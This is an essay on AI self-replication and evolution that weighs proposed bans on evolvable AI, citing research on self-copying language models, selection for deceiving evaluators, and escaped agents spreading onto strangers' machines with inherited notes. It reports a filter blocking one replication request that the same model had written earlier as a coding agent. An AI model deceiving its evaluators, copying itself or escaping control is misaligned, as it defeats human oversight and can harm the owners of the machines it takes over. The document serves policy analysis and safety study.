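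The three authors also point to open-weight models, which thousands of users modify for their own purposes, some of them malicious. Boudry compares these users to the many farmers who bred dogs and crops without any central plan. A criminal who breeds an AI for fraud may do great harm, but the harm comes from the criminal's intentions, not from blind selection. The distinction is fair, but it doesn't lessen the harm to victims, and such a breeder may well decide to let the AI spread.

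Boudry is less convincing on intelligence. Müller and colleagues argue that breeders could safely select for milk or fur because these traits don't help an animal escape, whereas AI developers select for cognitive ability, which may help an AI escape. Boudry replies that chess computers have become far stronger over decades without becoming harder to control. But a chess program is only good at chess. Developers want general agents that can program and administer servers, and an agent would need those same skills to set up a copy of itself elsewhere.

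Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, add that breeders of complex AI can only judge it by its behaviour, which makes rare failures hard to find. For example, if a system fails catastrophically once in 100,000 tasks, a test of 10,000 tasks has about a 90% chance of missing the failure. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, points out that dog breeders also knew nothing about genetics. That's true, but an AI system with a rare fault, unlike a dog, can have 200 identical copies at work within hours.

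The reply cites Air and colleagues' experiment as a case of unauthorized self-copying and as evidence that the threat is close. But the researchers had told the agents to spread, and exact copies are little evidence that agents would start to evolve.

Boudry objects to the reply's appeal to the precautionary principle because banning a technology can also lead to deaths, as he believes opposition to nuclear power has done. He also expects any feral AI to resemble computer viruses, which defenders have kept under control for decades. Yet he endorses a ban on releasing self-replicating agents into the wild, so the two sides mostly agree on a replication ban. Domestication also doesn't guarantee anything about the future. *Getting Back to Nature*, a review of domestic animals and plants that have returned to the wild, describes domestication as "not always a one-way process".

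### Breeding the wrong thing

People can also breed a dangerous system while fully controlling reproduction. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) models AI systems that design their own descendants while people decide how much computing power each descendant gets. If fooling the evaluators raises a system's chances of reproducing above what its real ability would give it, selection increases both ability and deception.

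Suppose one candidate deserves a score of 80 and gets it. Another deserves 75 but gets 85 by telling the evaluators what they want to hear. The evaluators keep the second, and the next generation descends from it. Harris suggests that basing reproduction on objective results, such as performance on a well-defined computing task, could reduce this risk.

The result assumes that fitness has an upper limit and that every system has some chance of producing a line of descendants just like itself, and these assumptions may not hold. Harris finds that without such conditions, fitness needn't rise. Still, *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a different model. When the evaluation rewards the wrong behaviour, producing more variants only gets the system to that behaviour faster. A replication ban can't do much about this, because every copy may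 be on the developer's own machines with the developer's approval.

### Language models that evolved

Whether a language model can evolve at all depends on how it reproduces. Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, compares five ways.

| How the model reproduces | What varies | Cost of a copy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| It copies its weights file | Nothing | A file copy | It replicates but can't evolve |
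| It writes a program that trains a new model | The text of the program | Training a tiny model | It replicates and evolves |
| It copies its weights with random changes | The weights | A file copy | The population dies out, stops varying or improves a little |
| It teaches a new model from its own output | The text of the program | Days of GPU time | The program survives almost exactly, the knowledge only in part |
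| It copies its weights and trains the copy further | The training text | One fine-tuning run | Hintze didn't test this |

Exact copies of a model's weights can't evolve because none is better or worse than its parent. One copy may run on a faster machine and produce more copies, but those copies don't inherit the machine.

The second method does allow evolution. Hintze's software gives a small model the prompt "Let there be life!", and the model writes out a program. The software runs the program, which builds a new model and trains it on the program's own text. The software then gives the new model the same prompt. Because language models generate text partly at random, the new model sometimes introduces a mutation by making a mistake in the program.

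The first of these models had about 1.2 million weights and a program of 1,791 bytes, shorter than a page of text. In three successive generations of 20 offspring each, 14, 15 and 14 were exact copies, and the rest failed. One saved its new model as "ox.tering.model" instead of "offspring.model", so the software couldn't find it. Hintze then added comments, which a computer ignores when it runs a program. One offspring changed "ever" to "evs." in a comment and still worked, and all 20 of its own offspring inherited the change.

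To see whether selection would improve the models, Hintze started a population of 100 with a model that copied itself exactly only about 5.5% of the time. Each model had a fixed budget of computing power, so efficient and accurate copiers left more working offspring. After 16 generations, 92% of offspring were exact copies. The improvement came from two accidental deletions of a line break. One made the models slightly larger, the other made them learn faster, and both spread through the population without anyone choosing them.

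Selection can also produce something useless. When Hintze rewarded speed alone, a variant that barely trained its offspring took over, and the population died out a generation later because the offspring couldn't reproduce. In another experiment, a line of models carried a small controller for a game of catching some falling blocks and avoiding others. The controller went from roughly chance to a perfect score in 107 steps, which took 1.25 hours on one GPU. Hintze warns that someone could instead select a small replicator for its ability to exploit a security weakness.

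These models could do almost nothing except copy themselves, and a large AI model had written the first program. Hintze therefore asked other models to write one. Five of nine flagship models succeeded, meaning that their program's offspring also had working offspring. Two of seven open-weight models with 14 to 32 billion weights also succeeded, but none of the 18 smaller or compressed models that Hintze ran locally did. The provider's content filter blocked the request to Claude Opus 5.5, although that model, working as a coding agent, had already written the programs for the other experiments.

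The third method, copying the weights with random changes, failed. Hintze ran 100 populations at each of four mutation rates. At the highest rate, most died out as damage built up, but 12 stopped evolving. In those 12, the models had turned the instruction that changes the weights into a comment, so it no longer ran. This helped them because an exact copy of a working model always works. Hintze concludes that evolution in such systems may limit itself. This result is a problem for a ban based on evolution, because the populations that stop varying copy themselves most reliably.

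Hintze also tried to have a real language model, Qwen3-0.6B, teach a child from scratch by a form of distillation. With 600 million weights, the model was too small to write the program unaided, so Hintze first trained it to write the program. Training a child on 2 billion tokens took about two days on a GPU that would cost $100 to $200 to rent for that long. The child copied the program almost perfectly, but on standard tests it beat guessing by only about a third as much as its parent did. A child trained on 10 billion tokens might know about two thirds of what its parent knew, but training 100 such children on one consumer graphics card would take four and a half years.

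So capable models probably can't evolve by teaching yet. Hintze didn't test a more worrying method, in which a model copies its weights and trains the copy a little further. This method takes little compute and keeps nearly all of the parent's knowledge, and people already use it to publish hundreds of modified Qwen models a day.

### What the criterion lets through

A legal test based on heritable variation would rarely cover ordinary services. Two hundred serving copies with the same weights can't evolve, and neither can a backup, so regulators wouldn't need exceptions for either.

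The ban also wouldn't cover an exact copy that spreads on stolen machines. If Air and colleagues' chain of copies had continued onto a million strangers' computers, the ban still wouldn't apply. Exact copies are easier to fight in one respect, because a defence that stops one may stop them all. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) points out that AI instances that share weights and infrastructure can all fail at once. But the copies can do plenty of damage before anyone finds that defence.

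The criterion is also too broad, because making variants and keeping the best is a standard way to develop AI. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion. About 10,000 agents tried different approaches, shared what they found and built on the most promising results. They reached the proposed solution in roughly 88 hours and spent another 17 verifying it with proof-checking software. Lo and Zhao compare this search to evolution. It would be absurd to ban it, or to ban a company from fine-tuning ten versions of a customer service model and releasing the best one.

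A legislator could exempt cases in which a person controls which variants get copied. This exemption would match the distinction between breeding and free evolution, and it would keep the fluid equations outside the ban. But the ban would then depend mostly on whether a person has control, and requiring variation would add little except a loophole for exact copies.

### Same weights, different memories

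Agents with identical weights can still behave very differently, because many of them keep notes. These differences are heritable if an agent passes its notes to its copies. Suppose one of two identical copies of an escaped agent learns that a certain cloud company doesn't check its customers' identities, and writes this down. If it gives its notes to every copy it makes, those copies start with an advantage that the other copy's descendants lack.

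Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, count it that way. They want regulators to look for five properties in the system around a model:

- it can replicate or create instances by itself
- its prompts, memories, tools or code persist and pass on
- it can change them, for example by rewriting or fine-tuning
- something rewards some versions over others
- it has access to an environment such as a browser, a command line or a cloud account

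There is already some evidence that inherited notes matter. In Anthropic's October study of small devices, small models became much better at installing other models once they could read earlier copies' notes.

Most assistants with a memory don't meet the conditions, though. A thousand people may use the same model, each with different notes about family birthdays and train times, but nobody starts a new assistant from another person's notes, so the differences aren't passed on. Claude Code's forks do inherit a whole conversation, but a fork can't start another fork, so the line ends after one generation.

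Notes can also spread improvements faster than natural selection can. In the worked example, a useful variant that starts at one in a million, instead of 1%, would need about 131 generations to reach half the population. If the copies can all read the same message board, they could all adopt it the same afternoon. Lo and Zhao call the inheritance of learned improvements Lamarckian, after the naturalist who thought animals passed on traits they acquired in life. They find that when learning is effective enough, it adapts a population faster than selection alone, and that agents which also generate and test their own variants adapt faster still. A test that applied only once some copies had outbred others would therefore miss the quickest route to adaptation.

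An inspector could use Rana and Singh's list to spot the danger before that happens, because checking it doesn't require following any generations of copies. It would work badly as a list of what to ban. An ordinary programming agent that launches subagents, saves notes, edits its own instructions and uses a command line has most of the five properties, and the company supplies the last one by picking the best version. The list is more useful for deciding who must keep records. Rana and Singh want developers of high-impact agents to record the lineage of prompts, memories, tools and fine-tuned parts, so that an investigator can see which version came from which.

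### The nine cases

The minimal version in the table bans AI systems whose copies vary, pass on their variations, and spread at different rates. The free-evolution version bans such systems only when no person controls which variants get copied.

| Case | What copies could inherit | Minimal version | Free-evolution version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoscaler | The same weights, without changes | Allowed | Allowed |
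| Backup | Nothing is running | Allowed | Allowed |
| Subagent team | Instructions and notes, until the task ends | Usually allowed, but unclear if the team copies its best members | Allowed |
| Download | The same weights, unless the user modifies them | Allowed if unmodified | Allowed |
| Rented server | The agent's notes, if it passes them on | Allowed, since there is only one new system | Allowed |
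| Forgotten agent | Its own notes from the day before | Allowed, since only one agent exists at a time | Allowed |
| Trained successor | New weights | Banned if the agent trains several and copies the best | Allowed while the operator controls which ones run |
| Deliberate release | Notes, code or weights, if the agent changes them | Allowed while the copies are exact | Allowed while the copies are exact |
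| Escaped copy | The same weights at first | Allowed until its copies vary | Allowed until its copies vary |

Both versions get the two most important cases wrong. A person could legally release an agent onto thousands of strangers' computers as long as it never changed. The escaped copy would also be legal, at least at first.

An escaped agent with a memory would probably start to vary almost immediately, because its copies would run on different machines and record different things. But a prosecutor would have to show that the differences passed from copy to copy and that some lines of copies were spreading faster than others. In the worked example, an investigator who examined 100 copies at the start would find about one of the harder-to-catch kind. Ten generations later, a sample of 100 would include about three, an increase that could easily be chance. By the 30th generation it would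 include about 19, which would be a clear trend. Each original copy could by then have 45 million descendants, if they had found enough machines to run on.
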